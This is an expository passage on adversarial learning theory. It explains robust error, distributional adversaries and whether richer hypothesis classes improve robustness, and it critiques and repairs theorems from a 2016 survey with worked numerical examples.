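# Accuracy, robustness and hypothesis-class richness in adversarial learning

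## What does it mean to learn against an adversary who chooses the test data?

Adversarial learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with opponents who shape the data a trained system receives so that the system fails. Most of its theory concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input, such as a photograph or a program file, and return a label, such as "stop sign" or "malicious". Engineers produce a classifier by running a learning algorithm on examples with known labels. It can label nearly every ordinary input correctly and still mislabel inputs that someone has altered very slightly. A taxonomy of such attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists stop signs that a classifier labelled as speed limit signs, and driving systems that steered into oncoming lanes after someone tampered with their camera images.

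Researchers studying this failure focus on accuracy on ordinary data, robustness (accuracy on altered data) and the richness of the set of candidate classifiers from which the algorithm picks. They mainly disagree about whether increasing one requires reducing another or using more training data. Understanding this dispute requires knowing the ordinary theory of learning first, and then where it fails against an adversary.

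### Learning from ordinary data

The ordinary theory starts with a data distribution D, a fixed probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label. The learner does not know D. It receives n training examples drawn independently from D and must return a classifier h. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. In classification, the loss is usually 1 if h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise, so its average over D is the probability that h misclassifies a fresh, unaltered example. This probability is the standard error of h, written err(h), and the standard accuracy is 1 − err(h).

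A learner chooses a function from a hypothesis class H, which its designer fixes before the data arrive. H might contain all straight-line boundaries, or all the functions that a neural network of a given design can compute as its p parameters vary. A class is richer when it contains more functions. The learner does not know D, so it cannot compute err(h). Instead, it picks the member of H that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, a procedure called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

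The standard promise for such a procedure is the PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". Fix a target error ε and a tolerated probability of failure δ. A learner has the guarantee for H if there is a number of examples, the same for every D, after which its output ĥ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

err(ĥ) ≤ min over h in H of err(h) + ε.

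The smallest such number is the sample complexity. In the realizable case, some member of H has zero error, so the minimum on the right is zero. In the agnostic case, H may have no such member, and the learner's error only has to be close to the lowest error in H.

One simple hypothesis class is the set of thresholds on a line, where the threshold at a labels x positive if x > a and negative otherwise. If some threshold is perfect for D, we can mark off a stretch of probability ε on each side of it. When the training set has a point in each stretch, every threshold that fits the training set lies within the two stretches and errs with probability at most ε. A given stretch contains none of the n training points with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn), so n = ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough for both stretches to contain a point with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, that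 is 74 examples.

A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension, v, is finite, and the worst-case sample complexity then grows roughly in proportion to v. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have v = 1, because they can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points positive and the right one negative. They are therefore learnable even though there are infinitely many of them, so the size of a class does not determine whether it is learnable. The number of parameters does not determine it either, because the class that labels x by the sign of sin(θx) has the single parameter θ and infinite VC dimension. The dual VC dimension, v*, swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in H for which every pattern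 of labels occurs at some point. For thresholds v* is also 1, and in general it is at most exponential in v.

### An adversary at test time

All of this assumes that the test examples come from the same D as the training examples. With an adversary, that assumption no longer holds. The adversary acts on the test inputs after training and may know the classifier. Attacks on the training set, which NIST classifies as poisoning, are a separate problem, and from here on we assume that the training examples are drawn from D.

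Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, describe such an adversary by a perturbation set U(x), the set of inputs into which the adversary may turn x. Often it is a ball, meaning all inputs within a radius ρ of x. For images the usual ball bounds the change in each pixel. The robust error of h is then the probability that a fresh example has at least one misclassified point in its perturbation set:

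rob(h) = probability over (x, y) from D that h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in U(x).

Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. If U(x) contains only x, robust error equals standard error. If U(x) is a ball centred at x, robust error is at least as large as standard error, because the ball contains x.

For example, suppose D puts probability 1/2 on a positive example at x = +1 and probability 1/2 on a negative example at x = −1, and let ρ = 0.3. The adversary can move the positive anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 and the negative anywhere from −1.3 to −0.7. The threshold at 0 labels all of these points correctly, so its standard and robust errors are both zero. The threshold at 0.9 also labels +1 and −1 correctly, so its standard error is zero. But the adversary can move every positive to 0.8, which this threshold labels negative. It still labels the negatives correctly wherever the adversary moves them,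 so its robust error is 1/2.

More data from D would not reveal the difference. Every training set, however large, consists of copies of +1 and −1, and every threshold from −1 up to (but not including) +1 fits it perfectly, so ERM does not favor 0 over 0.9. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, that the PAC guarantee concerns only the expected loss, so a classifier can be wrong throughout regions of low probability while its measured accuracy stays high, and an adversary can steer inputs into those regions. In the example, the region between −1 and +1 has probability zero, and all the mistakes made by the threshold at 0.9 fall there.

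One remedy is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the member of H with the fewest robust errors on the training set. A training example counts as a robust error if any point of its perturbation set is misclassified. Once the training set contains both labels, RERM rejects the threshold 0.9 and accepts only thresholds from −0.7 up to 0.7. For neural networks, checking every point of a perturbation set is usually infeasible, so practitioners approximate RERM by adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm searches for a damaging perturbation of each training example and the network trains on what the attack finds. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) treats adversarial training as RERM in this sense.

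Replacing err with rob on both sides of the inequality gives the robust version of the PAC guarantee. Realizable now means that some member of H has zero robust error, a stronger requirement than zero standard error. The guarantee also allows improper learners, which may return predictors outside H, while proper learners must return a member of H. This distinction matters much more under attack than in ordinary learning.

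Robust error counts the original example's label as correct, wherever the adversary moves the example. If ρ = 1.2 in the example, the adversary can move both the positive at +1 and the negative at −1 to −0.1. Any classifier must give −0.1 a single label, so its robust error is at least 1/2, although the threshold at 0 still has standard error zero. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) states the general condition that zero robust error is possible only if the two classes lie at least 2ρ apart. It also discusses other definitions under which a perfect classifier does not automatically incur such errors. One of these compares the prediction at x′ with the true label of x′. It agrees with the original definition when perturbations are too small to change an input's true label. When perturbations are larger, a claim that robustness is impossible may depend partly on which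 definition is used.

### Moved points and chosen distributions

So far the adversary has altered examples one at a time. Papernot and colleagues instead describe most attacks as modifying the distribution D itself, which creates a mismatch between the data used for learning and the data the model receives in use. Their "no free lunch" theorems rest on this description. We call the modified distribution the adversarial distribution, D′. Under a suitable limit on D′, an adversary who chooses the test distribution poses the same threat as one who perturbs each input.

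The suitable limit is the infinity-Wasserstein distance, which is defined using couplings of D and D′. A coupling is a joint distribution over pairs (x, x′) where x follows D and x′ follows D′. It acts as a plan for moving probability from D to D′, recording where each bit starts and where it ends up. The distance is the length of the longest move, ignoring moves of probability zero, under the plan that makes this length as small as possible. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) explains in plain words that D′ is within ρ of D if one can produce it by moving each point by at most ρ. The set of all such D′ is the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around D.

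The adversary must not be able to change labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) ensures this by defining the distance between two examples as infinite whenever their labels differ, so any label change would exceed a finite budget.

Then, for every classifier h,

rob(h) = the largest standard error of h under any D′ in the ball.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove an equality of this kind, and the idea takes two steps. First, suppose the adversary moves each x to a misclassified point in its perturbation set if there is one, and leaves x alone otherwise. The resulting points have some distribution D′. No point has moved further than ρ, so D′ is in the ball, and the standard error of h under D′ is exactly rob(h). The worst distribution in the ball is therefore at least as bad as the worst perturbations.

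For the other direction, take any D′ in the ball. A transport plan pairs each point x′ drawn from D′ with a starting point x at most ρ away, so x′ is in the perturbation set of x. If h errs on x′, then x counts towards the robust error. The standard error under D′ therefore cannot exceed rob(h). Together, the two directions show that the worst-case standard error over the ball equals rob(h).

In the worked example with the threshold at 0.9, the worst D′ has its positives at 0.8 and its negatives still at −1. It lies at distance 0.2 from D, within the budget of 0.3, and the threshold's standard error under it is 1/2. The worst D′ depends on h, so against a threshold at −0.9 the adversary would shift the negatives instead of the positives.

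The infinity-Wasserstein distance limits the longest move, while other Wasserstein distances limit some average of the moves. Pydi and Jog show that an adversary with the same budget in any of these other distances is at least as powerful. In the example, the threshold at 0 was perfect against moves of at most 0.3. If only the average move of the positives has to stay within 0.3, the adversary can leave seven positives in ten where they are and move the other three a full unit, to 0, where the threshold labels them negative. So a result about "Wasserstein robustness" is not necessarily a result about adversarial examples, and whether it is depends on which distance it uses.

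The equality also needs some technical conditions. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives a short proof for losses that are continuous or take only finitely many values. The proof picks a worst perturbation for every point, which works only if the perturbed points together have a probability distribution. Probabilities are defined only for measurable sets. An adversary can make h misclassify a negative example that lies within ρ of the region h labels positive, so the robust error involves the probability of that region enlarged by ρ on all sides. Pydi and Jog prove in their 2022 paper that the enlarged region can fall outside the Borel sets (the standard family of measurable sets, built up from open sets) even when the original region is a Borel set. In that case the definition of robust error fails, so the question of equivalence does not arise.

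They then repair it in ordinary d-dimensional space by using Lebesgue's larger family of measurable sets. The enlarged region sits between an open set and a closed set that differ by a set of zero volume, which makes it measurable, and the equality holds for every Lebesgue measurable decision region. In more general spaces, the equality holds for Borel regions once the family of measurable sets is extended in a similar way, and there the worst D′ comes from a deterministic rule that sends each x to one x′. For losses other than the 0–1 loss, a mild regularity condition suffices, and every Borel measurable loss meets it. The measurability problem does not arise for the classifiers people use. A threshold, or a network that labels inputs by the sign of a continuous score, has an open region for one label and a closed region for the other, and both remain measurable when enlarged. "Adversarial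 examples" and "adversarial distributions" therefore describe the same problem, as long as the adversary can move each input anywhere within a ball of radius ρ but cannot change its label.

Montasser also considers test examples that are entirely arbitrary. To obtain guarantees in this setting, the learner is also allowed to see the unlabelled test examples as a batch before classifying them and to decline to classify some.

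### Approximation error and estimation error

The error of a learned classifier ĥ has two parts. The approximation error, the minimum of err(h) over H, is the error of the best classifier in H, and it would remain however much data the learner had. The estimation error, err(ĥ) minus that minimum, arises because the learner had to choose ĥ using finite data. Robust error splits the same way, with rob in place of err throughout.

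The two approximation errors can differ widely for the same class. Suppose H contains only the thresholds at −0.9 and 0.9. In the worked example, both classify unaltered data perfectly, so the standard approximation error is zero, but each has robust error 1/2, so the robust approximation error is 1/2. Adding the threshold at 0 to H reduces the robust approximation error to zero. The standard approximation error was already zero, so a designer who looked only at standard error would see no reason to add that threshold.

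In the textbook account, enlarging H lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error, because a very small class may contain no good classifier and a very large one contains many that fit the training set by luck. For a finite class of |H| classifiers in the realizable case, ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough for ERM to reach standard error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Each doubling of the class thus adds (ln 2)/ε to the bound, or about 14 examples at ε = 0.05. On this account, the best class has intermediate richness, and it becomes richer as the amount of data grows.

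A larger class cannot have a larger approximation error, whether standard or robust, because adding candidates cannot raise a minimum. This half of the expectation is true by definition. The half about estimation error comes from bounds that have to hold for the worst possible D. On a particular D, the estimation error depends a good deal on how the learner chooses among the classifiers that fit the training data. Suppose the class is all thresholds and the learner places its threshold midway between the nearest positive and the nearest negative training example. In the worked example, it returns 0, which has zero robust error, as soon as it has seen one example of each label, and ten draws achieve this with probability 0.998. Plain ERM on the same class may return 0.9 even after a million draws, and its robust estimation error is then still 1/2. Richness alone therefore does not settle the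 estimation error, and the second half of the expectation needs to be tested on particular distributions and learners.

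## Why can a richer hypothesis class weaken the adversary?

Papernot and colleagues begin the theoretical part of their 2016 survey by noting that no adversary can fool a classifier that labels every possible input correctly. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle, since an adversarial example can exist only where the classifier is already wrong. They then ask whether a richer hypothesis class, which usually predicts better given enough data, also leaves the adversary fewer errors to exploit.

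Their illustration is a plane of positive and negative points. Over most of the plane, a straight line separates the two labels well. In the top left corner the true boundary is far from straight, but D puts little probability there, so a linear classifier can get the corner wrong while adding almost nothing to its standard error. An adversary who draws every test point from a small oval in that corner makes this classifier err often. Choosing a different line does not help, because even the best line for the points in the oval misclassifies many of them. A curved boundary can avoid these errors by following the true one.

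### Attacks that no member of the class withstands

Write err(h; D) for the standard error of h under D, err(h; D′) for its standard error under the adversarial distribution, and L for the lowest err(h; D) in H. Papernot and colleagues call D′ an α-effective attack against H and D if

min over h in H of err(h; D′) = L + α.

The learner can switch to the hypothesis in H that performs best on D′, but when α > 0 it still performs worse than it did on D.

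They considered a weaker definition, under which an attack is effective if it raises the error of the classifier in use. They rejected it because different training data can prevent those errors. In the earlier threshold example, suppose H contains every threshold and the learner has returned 0.9. Moving the positives to 0.8 makes this classifier mislabel them. But the threshold at 0 classifies the moved points perfectly, so α = 0, and adding one moved point to the training set rules out 0.9. Now suppose H contains only the thresholds at −0.9 and 0.9. If the adversary moves the positives to 0.8 and the negatives to −0.8, each threshold gets half of the points wrong, so α = 1/2 and no training set can lower the error.

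An appendix to the survey gives a similar example in the plane. The hypothesis class contains single lines and pairs of lines. One pair is very close to the true boundary, but the training set leads the learner to a poor choice. Spreading the training points differently, or adding the adversarial examples to the original set, leads it to a much better one. "More data" in this argument means data from other parts of the input space. Further draws from D may change nothing, as with the threshold at 0.9.

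The definition puts no limit on D′, but if D′ lies in the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around D, every member of H has robust error at least L + α, because robust error is the largest standard error over that ball. The robust errors can all be higher than any single D′ in the ball would imply. Suppose D consists of one input with label 1, the adversary can turn it into u or w, and H has two members, one wrong only at u and the other only at w. Both have robust error 1. But any D′ in the ball splits its probability between the original input, u and w, so one of the two classifiers errs on at most half of it, and α is at most 1/2. An adversary who sees the classifier before choosing D′ can therefore do more damage than α measures.

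Papernot and colleagues leave open when α-effective attacks exist for an attacker with limited means. They rely on the picture of the sparse corner to make such attacks plausible. Later work constructed explicit tasks on which all simple classifiers fail.

### The loss that no choice from H avoids

People who deploy a classifier often do not know whether anyone will attack it. The survey models this by supposing that an attacker is present with probability q, strictly between 0 and 1. The overall loss of h is then

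(1 − q) err(h; D) + q err(h; D′).

Theorem 1 states that if an attack is α-effective with α ≥ α₀ > 0, every member of H has overall loss at least L + qα₀. The same bound holds for a learner who picks at random among finitely many members.

Since L is the lowest error in H under D, every h in H has err(h; D) ≥ L. By the definition of the attack, every h also has err(h; D′) ≥ L + α₀. Weighting these inequalities by 1 − q and q and adding them gives a lower bound of L + qα₀. If the learner chooses h at random, its error under either distribution is an average of the members' errors, which cannot be below the smallest of them, so both inequalities still hold. Randomizing doesn't help the learner here because D′ is the same whatever the learner does. The game would be different if the adversary could see the mixture and respond to it.

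The survey has no numerical example, but one can be built with two inputs. Let D put probability 0.9 on a point a and 0.1 on a point b, let D′ put 0.7 on a and 0.3 on b, and let every label be 1. The small class H consists of the two functions that label b as 0, so both err on b. The better one labels a correctly and has error 0.1 under D and 0.3 under D′, so L = 0.1 and α = 0.2. With q = 1/2, its overall loss is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2, which equals the bound L + qα. More training data would not reduce this loss, because the learner already has the best function in H. The richer class of all four functions on the two points also contains the function that labels both points 1, which has an overall loss of 0.

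### A richer class facing the same attack

Theorem 2 is meant to turn this kind of improvement into a general guarantee. It uses a larger class H′ that contains H and is "β-rich", which means, in the survey's gloss, that H′ achieves a lower minimum loss than H against any possible distribution. Call the lowest error that any function at all can reach under a distribution P the floor of P. The floor is above zero only when the same input can carry different labels. The formal condition is that for every P,

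min over h in H′ of err(h; P) ≤ min{floor of P, (min over h in H of err(h; P)) − β}.

Theorem 2 then states that if the attacker uses an attack that is α₀-effective against H and the learner chooses from H′, some member of H′ has overall loss at most L + qα₀ − β. It also assumes that the floor of D is far below L − β and the floor of D′ is far below L + α₀ − β, which leaves room for an improvement of β. Papernot and colleagues list these ways to enlarge a class: adding input features, using non-linear kernels in support vector machines, adding neurons to a network, and combining the outputs of several classifiers in an ensemble.

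The attack in Theorem 2 is effective against H, but the defender has switched to H′. The paper adds that if the attacker finds an attack that is effective against H′, Theorem 1 applies to H′ instead, and the defender cannot benefit from the richer class. That last claim is slightly too strong. Suppose the example has a third point c, also with label 1, to which D gives no probability. Suppose also that all members of H err on b and c, and that a middle class adds functions that are right on a and b but still wrong on c. Under the original D′, the middle class loses nothing. If the attacker notices the change and moves the 0.3 from b to c, both classes lose 0.3 under attack. Overall, the middle class then loses 0.15 and the small class 0.2, because the middle class keeps its advantage on the days without an attacker. Adding functions cannot raise the lowest error under any distribution, so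 even an attacker who adapts cannot make the richer class worse than H as long as the learner finds its best member, though the gain under attack may disappear.

### Two faults in the theorem

As written, the definition of β-richness cannot be satisfied by any class for any β > 0. For every non-empty H, there is a distribution that puts all its probability on one input, with the label that some member of H gives it. H has error zero on this distribution, so H′ would need an error of at most −β, which is impossible. Theorem 2 is therefore vacuously true. The intended word seems to be "max" rather than "min", so that H′ would have to either improve on H by β or reach the floor. The theorem's side assumptions support this reading, because assuming that the floors are far below the other term is useful only if the larger of the two terms counts.

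With "max" the definition can be satisfied, but on an infinite input space it is very demanding. Let H be the thresholds on a line. Mark m points on the line, label each by a fair coin toss, and let P be uniform over these labelled points. The floor is zero. A threshold to the left of all the points labels them all positive and one to the right labels them all negative, so one of the two errs on at most half. For every labelling, a β-rich H′ must therefore contain a classifier that errs on at most a fraction 1/2 − β of the points (or on none, if β exceeds 1/2). Any fixed classifier does that well with probability at most e^(−2β²m), and a class of finite VC dimension v can label m points in at most (em/v)^v different ways once m ≥ v. The product of these bounds tends to zero as m grows, so for large m there is a labelling on which no classifier in such a class does that well. A β-rich H′ must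 then have infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. The theorem requires an improvement only under D and D′, so the definition could have required only that.

The second fault is in the proof, and changing "min" to "max" does not remove it. In the proof, h′ is the member of H′ that is best for D′, so richness implies err(h′; D′) ≤ L + α₀ − β. The proof also uses richness to derive err(h′; D) ≤ L − β, but richness implies this bound only for the member of H′ that is best for D, which may be a different function.

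The conclusion can also fail, as the two-point example shows if the label of a under D′ is changed to 0. The small class still has lowest error 0.1 under D and 0.3 under D′, since it contains a function for either label of a. The class of all functions can reach zero error under each distribution separately, so it is β-rich in the repaired sense. With β = 0.05 the side assumptions also hold, and Theorem 2 gives an overall loss of at most 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. But a classifier must assign a single label to the point a. If it assigns 1, it is wrong on a whenever the attacker is present, which adds 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to the loss. If it assigns 0, it is wrong on a whenever the attacker is absent, which adds 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Every function therefore has an overall loss of at least 0.35, which is above the theorem's bound of 0.15.

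| Class and labels | Lowest error under D | Lowest error under D′ | Lowest overall loss (q = 1/2) | Theorem's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small class, a has label 1 under both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | at least 0.2 |
| All functions, a has label 1 under both | 0 | 0 | 0 | at most 0.15 |
| Small class, a has label 0 under D′ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | at least 0.2 |
| All functions, a has label 0 under D′ | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | at most 0.15 |

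Only the last row contradicts its bound. Theorem 1 still holds in the third row, but its bound is now far below the real loss because no member of the small class is best for both distributions. The richer class still has a lower loss than the small one, 0.35 against 0.55, so richness helps in this case even though the stated guarantee fails.

If richness is weakened to cover only D and D′, the proof can fail even when no labels conflict. Suppose D and D′ share no inputs, every label is 1, and H contains a single classifier with error 0.1 under D and 0.3 under D′. Now add two classifiers, one always right under D and always wrong under D′, and the other the reverse. The lowest error under each distribution falls to zero. With q = 1/2, however, each new classifier has an overall loss of 1/2, so the original, with a loss of 0.2, is still the best choice when the distribution isn't known in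 advance.

### One classifier for both distributions

Neither failure occurs if a single function provides both improvements. Suppose H′ contains an h′ with err(h′; D) ≤ L − β and err(h′; D′) ≤ L + α₀ − β. Weighting these losses by 1 − q and q gives an overall loss of at most L + qα₀ − β, and by Theorem 1 every member of H has an overall loss at least β higher than that bound. The 2016 argument therefore supports the claim that a richer class weakens the attack when one classifier in it achieves lower loss on both the ordinary and the adversarial distribution.

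The sparse-corner picture satisfies this condition if H′ contains the true boundary, which is correct in the corner and everywhere else. Even then, the proof's choice would be unsafe because D′ covers only the oval. A classifier that follows the true boundary inside the oval but is wrong everywhere else in the plane is also a best classifier for D′.

Researchers in domain adaptation, who study training on one distribution for use on another, quantify this condition. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) write λ* for the lowest err(h; D) + err(h; D′) that a single member of H achieves. In the two-point example with all functions available, λ* is 0 when the labels agree and 0.7 when the label of a changes. With q = 1/2, the lowest overall loss is half of λ*, which gives the 0 and the 0.35 in the table.

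λ* appears in a bound on the error under the new distribution that Zhao and colleagues take from Ben-David and colleagues (2007). Leaving sampling error aside, the idea is as follows. Let h* be the member that achieves λ*, and let h be any other member. Wherever h errs under D′, either h* errs too or the two disagree. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any region on which two members of H disagree. The probability that h and h* disagree under D′ is then at most d more than under D, and under D they can disagree only where one of them errs. Adding up,

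err(h; D′) ≤ err(h; D) + d + λ*.

As H grows, λ* falls or stays the same because there are more candidates for h*, while d rises or stays the same because there are more regions of disagreement. Zhao and colleagues point out that a distance of this kind is zero for any two distributions if the class contains only the constant functions, and that it becomes the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability over all events, if the class contains every measurable function. If D and D′ share no inputs, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is useless, even when λ* is zero. So a richer class can contain a classifier that is good on both distributions while making that classifier harder to identify using evidence from D.

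Their paper also gives an example where richness makes no difference because of how the inputs are encoded. Training inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Test inputs are uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The classifier that outputs 1 exactly between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect on both, so λ* = 0 for any class that contains it. Suppose we shift the training inputs up by 1 and the test inputs down by 1. Both are then uniform from 0 to 1, but the training labels are 1 above 1/2 and the test labels are 1 below it. At each point, every classifier of the shifted inputs is wrong on exactly one of the two distributions, so λ* = 1 even for the class of all functions. Of the ways to enlarge a class that Papernot and colleagues list, adding features could fix this if one feature recorded which interval an input came from, but adding neurons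 could not, because they would receive the same shifted number.

The repaired claim applies to only one D′ at a time. If the adversary can choose any D′ in the infinity-Wasserstein ball, h′ needs low robust error. A designer then has to ask how rich a class must be to contain such a classifier.

### The data that the theorems leave out

Papernot and colleagues warn that complexity "is not free". A richer class may overfit, that is, fit the training set only by luck, and they write that a shortage of data may rule out the use of their result in practice. With a dataset of fixed size, their advice is to search by experiment for the level of complexity that best balances resilience and precision. The survey's introduction accordingly describes the "no free lunch" theorem as characterizing the trade-off between accuracy and robustness "when learning from limited data". (*Generalized No Free Lunch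 Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, from 2018, shares the phrase but concerns a different result, which starts from a problem on which every estimator is vulnerable.)

Neither theorem contains n, though. The survey assumes enough data for the learned classifier to be practically the best one in its class, which a footnote defends as realistic in many applications. The theorems therefore compare only approximation errors. The claim that richer classes need more data comes from the textbook account of estimation error. The survey includes this account but proves nothing about how the two kinds of error interact under attack.

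In the two-point example, how much data is enough depends on the probability D gives to b. Suppose all labels are again 1 and the learner uses ERM on the class of all functions. If the training set contains both a and b, ERM returns the perfect function. If b is missing, two functions fit equally well, one right on b and one wrong, and the learner has no basis for choosing between them. The probability that n draws from D miss b is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 44 examples. If D gave b a probability of 1 in 1,000, getting below 1% would take 4,603 examples. If D gave b zero probability, no number of examples would be enough, and an adversary could put all of D′ on b.

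The same reasoning works for larger problems. Suppose D′ never gives a labelled example more than k times the probability that D gives it. Then err(h; D′) ≤ k err(h; D) for every h, so a learner that wants error ε under D′ can aim for ε/k under D. For a finite class in the realizable case, the earlier bound of ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples becomes k ln(|H|/δ)/ε. The sparser the region the adversary picks, the larger k is, so any class that has to learn what happens there from D needs more examples. The small class in the example avoids this only because it is wrong on b regardless of the data. If the training data never include b, the richer class can at worst make the same mistake, so in this example scarce data remove the benefit of richness without making it harmful. For richness to do harm, there must be some other problem, such as noisy labels that the richer class can fit and the small one cannot,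 or unseen inputs on which the small class was right.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) study how much a learner can achieve when a classifier that serves both distributions is known to exist but D′ is otherwise arbitrary. They identify two obstacles that remain even when the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension and contains the true labelling. First, the learner may be unable to predict labels far from its training examples. Second, whatever classifier the learner returns, an adversary who finds one input it mislabels can fill the test set with copies of that input, so even an almost perfect classifier can get every test example wrong. They carried out this attack in an experiment with handwritten letters.

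Their learner avoids this problem by rejecting some of the unlabelled test inputs. The sum of its error rate under D′ and its rejection rate under D then shrinks like √(v/n), up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning in the realizable case achieves v/n, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes. Reaching a combined rate of ε therefore takes on the order of v/ε² training examples, compared with v/ε in ordinary learning. At ε = 0.05, that is 20 times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, even though the class contains a function that makes no errors on either distribution.

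They also treat the agnostic case, where they assume that some function in the class has error at most η under both the training and the test distribution, and that the learner knows η. This is almost exactly the repaired condition. They show that under this assumption no learner can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η. For η = 0.01, √η is 0.1, ignoring constants. So even if a richer class contains a classifier with 1% error on both distributions, the learner may still do several times worse than that classifier, and more data does not close the gap.

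The version of the survey that appeared at a 2018 security conference has neither theorem in its main text. None of the three contributions it lists is a "no free lunch" result, and its conclusions come straight after the section on defences, privacy and fairness. Papernot and colleagues do not explain the change, so it is no evidence that they had found the faults described above. They keep a weaker form of the old argument in one sentence, which says that the complexity of a model's outputs makes attacks hard to resist, but that a model needs this complexity to be trained to be robust at all. They call this a paradox that may put the defender at a fundamental disadvantage.

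## How much more complex must a robust classifier be?

A richer hypothesis class lowers robust error only if it contains a robust classifier that the smaller class lacks. How complex that classifier must be depends on what one measures. Some theorists fix a task and ask how complicated a decision rule must be to withstand the adversary. Others fix a training set with noisy labels and count the parameters a model needs to fit it with a smooth function.

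### A task on which every linear classifier fails

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks for which robust classifiers exist but none is simple. In the easiest of these tasks, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, each of the d input coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to ρ = 1/2. The simple classifiers are linear, meaning they return the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

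With d = 40,000 and every weight equal to 1, the sum for a positive example averages 0.02 × 40,000 = 800 with a standard deviation of about 200, so it is negative only about 3 times in 100,000. Adding independent random noise between −1/2 and 1/2 to each coordinate hardly matters, because the changes mostly cancel and the standard deviation rises only to about 208. But if an adversary lowers every coordinate of a positive example by 1/2, the sum falls by 20,000 and the classifier is almost always wrong.

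Other weights do not solve the problem. Scale them so that their absolute values add up to 1, and let F be the total weight of the coordinates that push the sum towards the correct label. The correct label wins by F − (1 − F) = 2F − 1, and the adversary can reduce this by 1/2, so the classifier survives only if F exceeds 3/4. But F averages at most 0.51, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 3/4 on at most 0.51/0.75 = 68% of examples. Every linear classifier therefore has robust error of at least 32%. Nakkiran's own proof gives a smaller constant but covers other values of ρ. (It contains a slip: the paper puts the average of a coordinate in the direction of its label at 0.01 instead of 0.02, and for ρ between the two the plain sum is in fact robust when d is large.)

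A robust classifier rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1, whichever is nearer, and then adds the rounded values. Rounding undoes every change of up to 1/2, so the robust error equals the standard error of the classifier that sums without rounding, 3 in 100,000.

This task also gives an example of an attack in which one D′ defeats the whole class, a possibility that Papernot and colleagues could only make plausible. Suppose the adversary shifts every coordinate by just 0.02 against the label. Each coordinate then has mean zero under both labels, and a calculation with second and fourth moments shows that every linear classifier misclassifies at least one-twelfth of examples. Since the lowest error under D is close to zero, the attack is α-effective with α of at least about 0.08.

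Nakkiran also found a trade-off within the linear class. A classifier that uses a single coordinate has standard and robust error of 49%, because a change of 1/2 cannot flip that coordinate's sign. A classifier that adds up many coordinates has much lower standard error, but small changes to all of them defeat it. For weights of 0 or 1 and ρ = 1/2, his argument with the corrected average gives

rob(h) + err(h)^0.16 ≥ 1,

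so a standard error of 1% implies a robust error of at least 52%. The task itself involves no such trade-off, since the rounding classifier does well on both counts. Nakkiran suggests that the accuracy people lose in practice when they train for robustness may likewise come from the classifiers they use.

The rounding rule is more complex than a linear one, but the class that contains it need not have a higher VC dimension, which is the measure of richness that matters for sample complexity. Linear classifiers of this kind have VC dimension d, and so does the class that rounds first and then applies a linear classifier, because it can label a set of points in every possible way only if linear classifiers can do so for the rounded points. A designer who knows what the adversary can do may therefore gain robustness by choosing a different class with the same VC dimension.

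### When the robust rule is exponentially harder to compute

Nakkiran's second construction rules out computationally simple fixes like rounding. The label is g(z), where z is a string of d random bits and g is a fixed function that is hard to compute. The input encodes both z and the label, but only the encoding of z withstands an attack.

Each bit of z is encoded as a pair of coordinates. The first is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is the same number plus half the bit, wrapping around at 1. The label is encoded in d further pairs. The two numbers in each of these pairs differ by 2ρ if the label is 1 and are equal if it is 0. Every coordinate taken alone is uniform between 0 and 1. A simple classifier computes the label from the small differences and makes no errors on ordinary data. It also tolerates random noise, because it can check d copies of the label.

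The adversary moves the two members of each label pair towards each other by ρ, which removes the difference between them. But when ρ is below 1/8, the adversary can only change the difference in a z pair by less than 1/4, so a classifier can still distinguish a difference of 1/2 from none. After the attack, the only way to find the label is to decode z and compute g(z).

The result depends on g being hard to compute. Nakkiran assumes that no algorithm faster than some exponential in d predicts g(z) noticeably better than guessing. Every faster classifier then has robust error close to 1/2, while one that computes g has robust error zero. Such functions provably exist, because a function chosen at random has this property with constant probability. The obvious way to compute a random function is to use a lookup table with one entry per string, which takes more than a billion entries for d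 = 30. Nakkiran concedes that such labels are unlikely to occur in nature and suggests a weaker version of the assumption, in which g is hard only for neural networks of the size under consideration.

The difficulty here is storage, not learning. A designer who already had the table could write down the robust classifier without training data, but would still need somewhere to store the table.

### Network sizes for old data and new data

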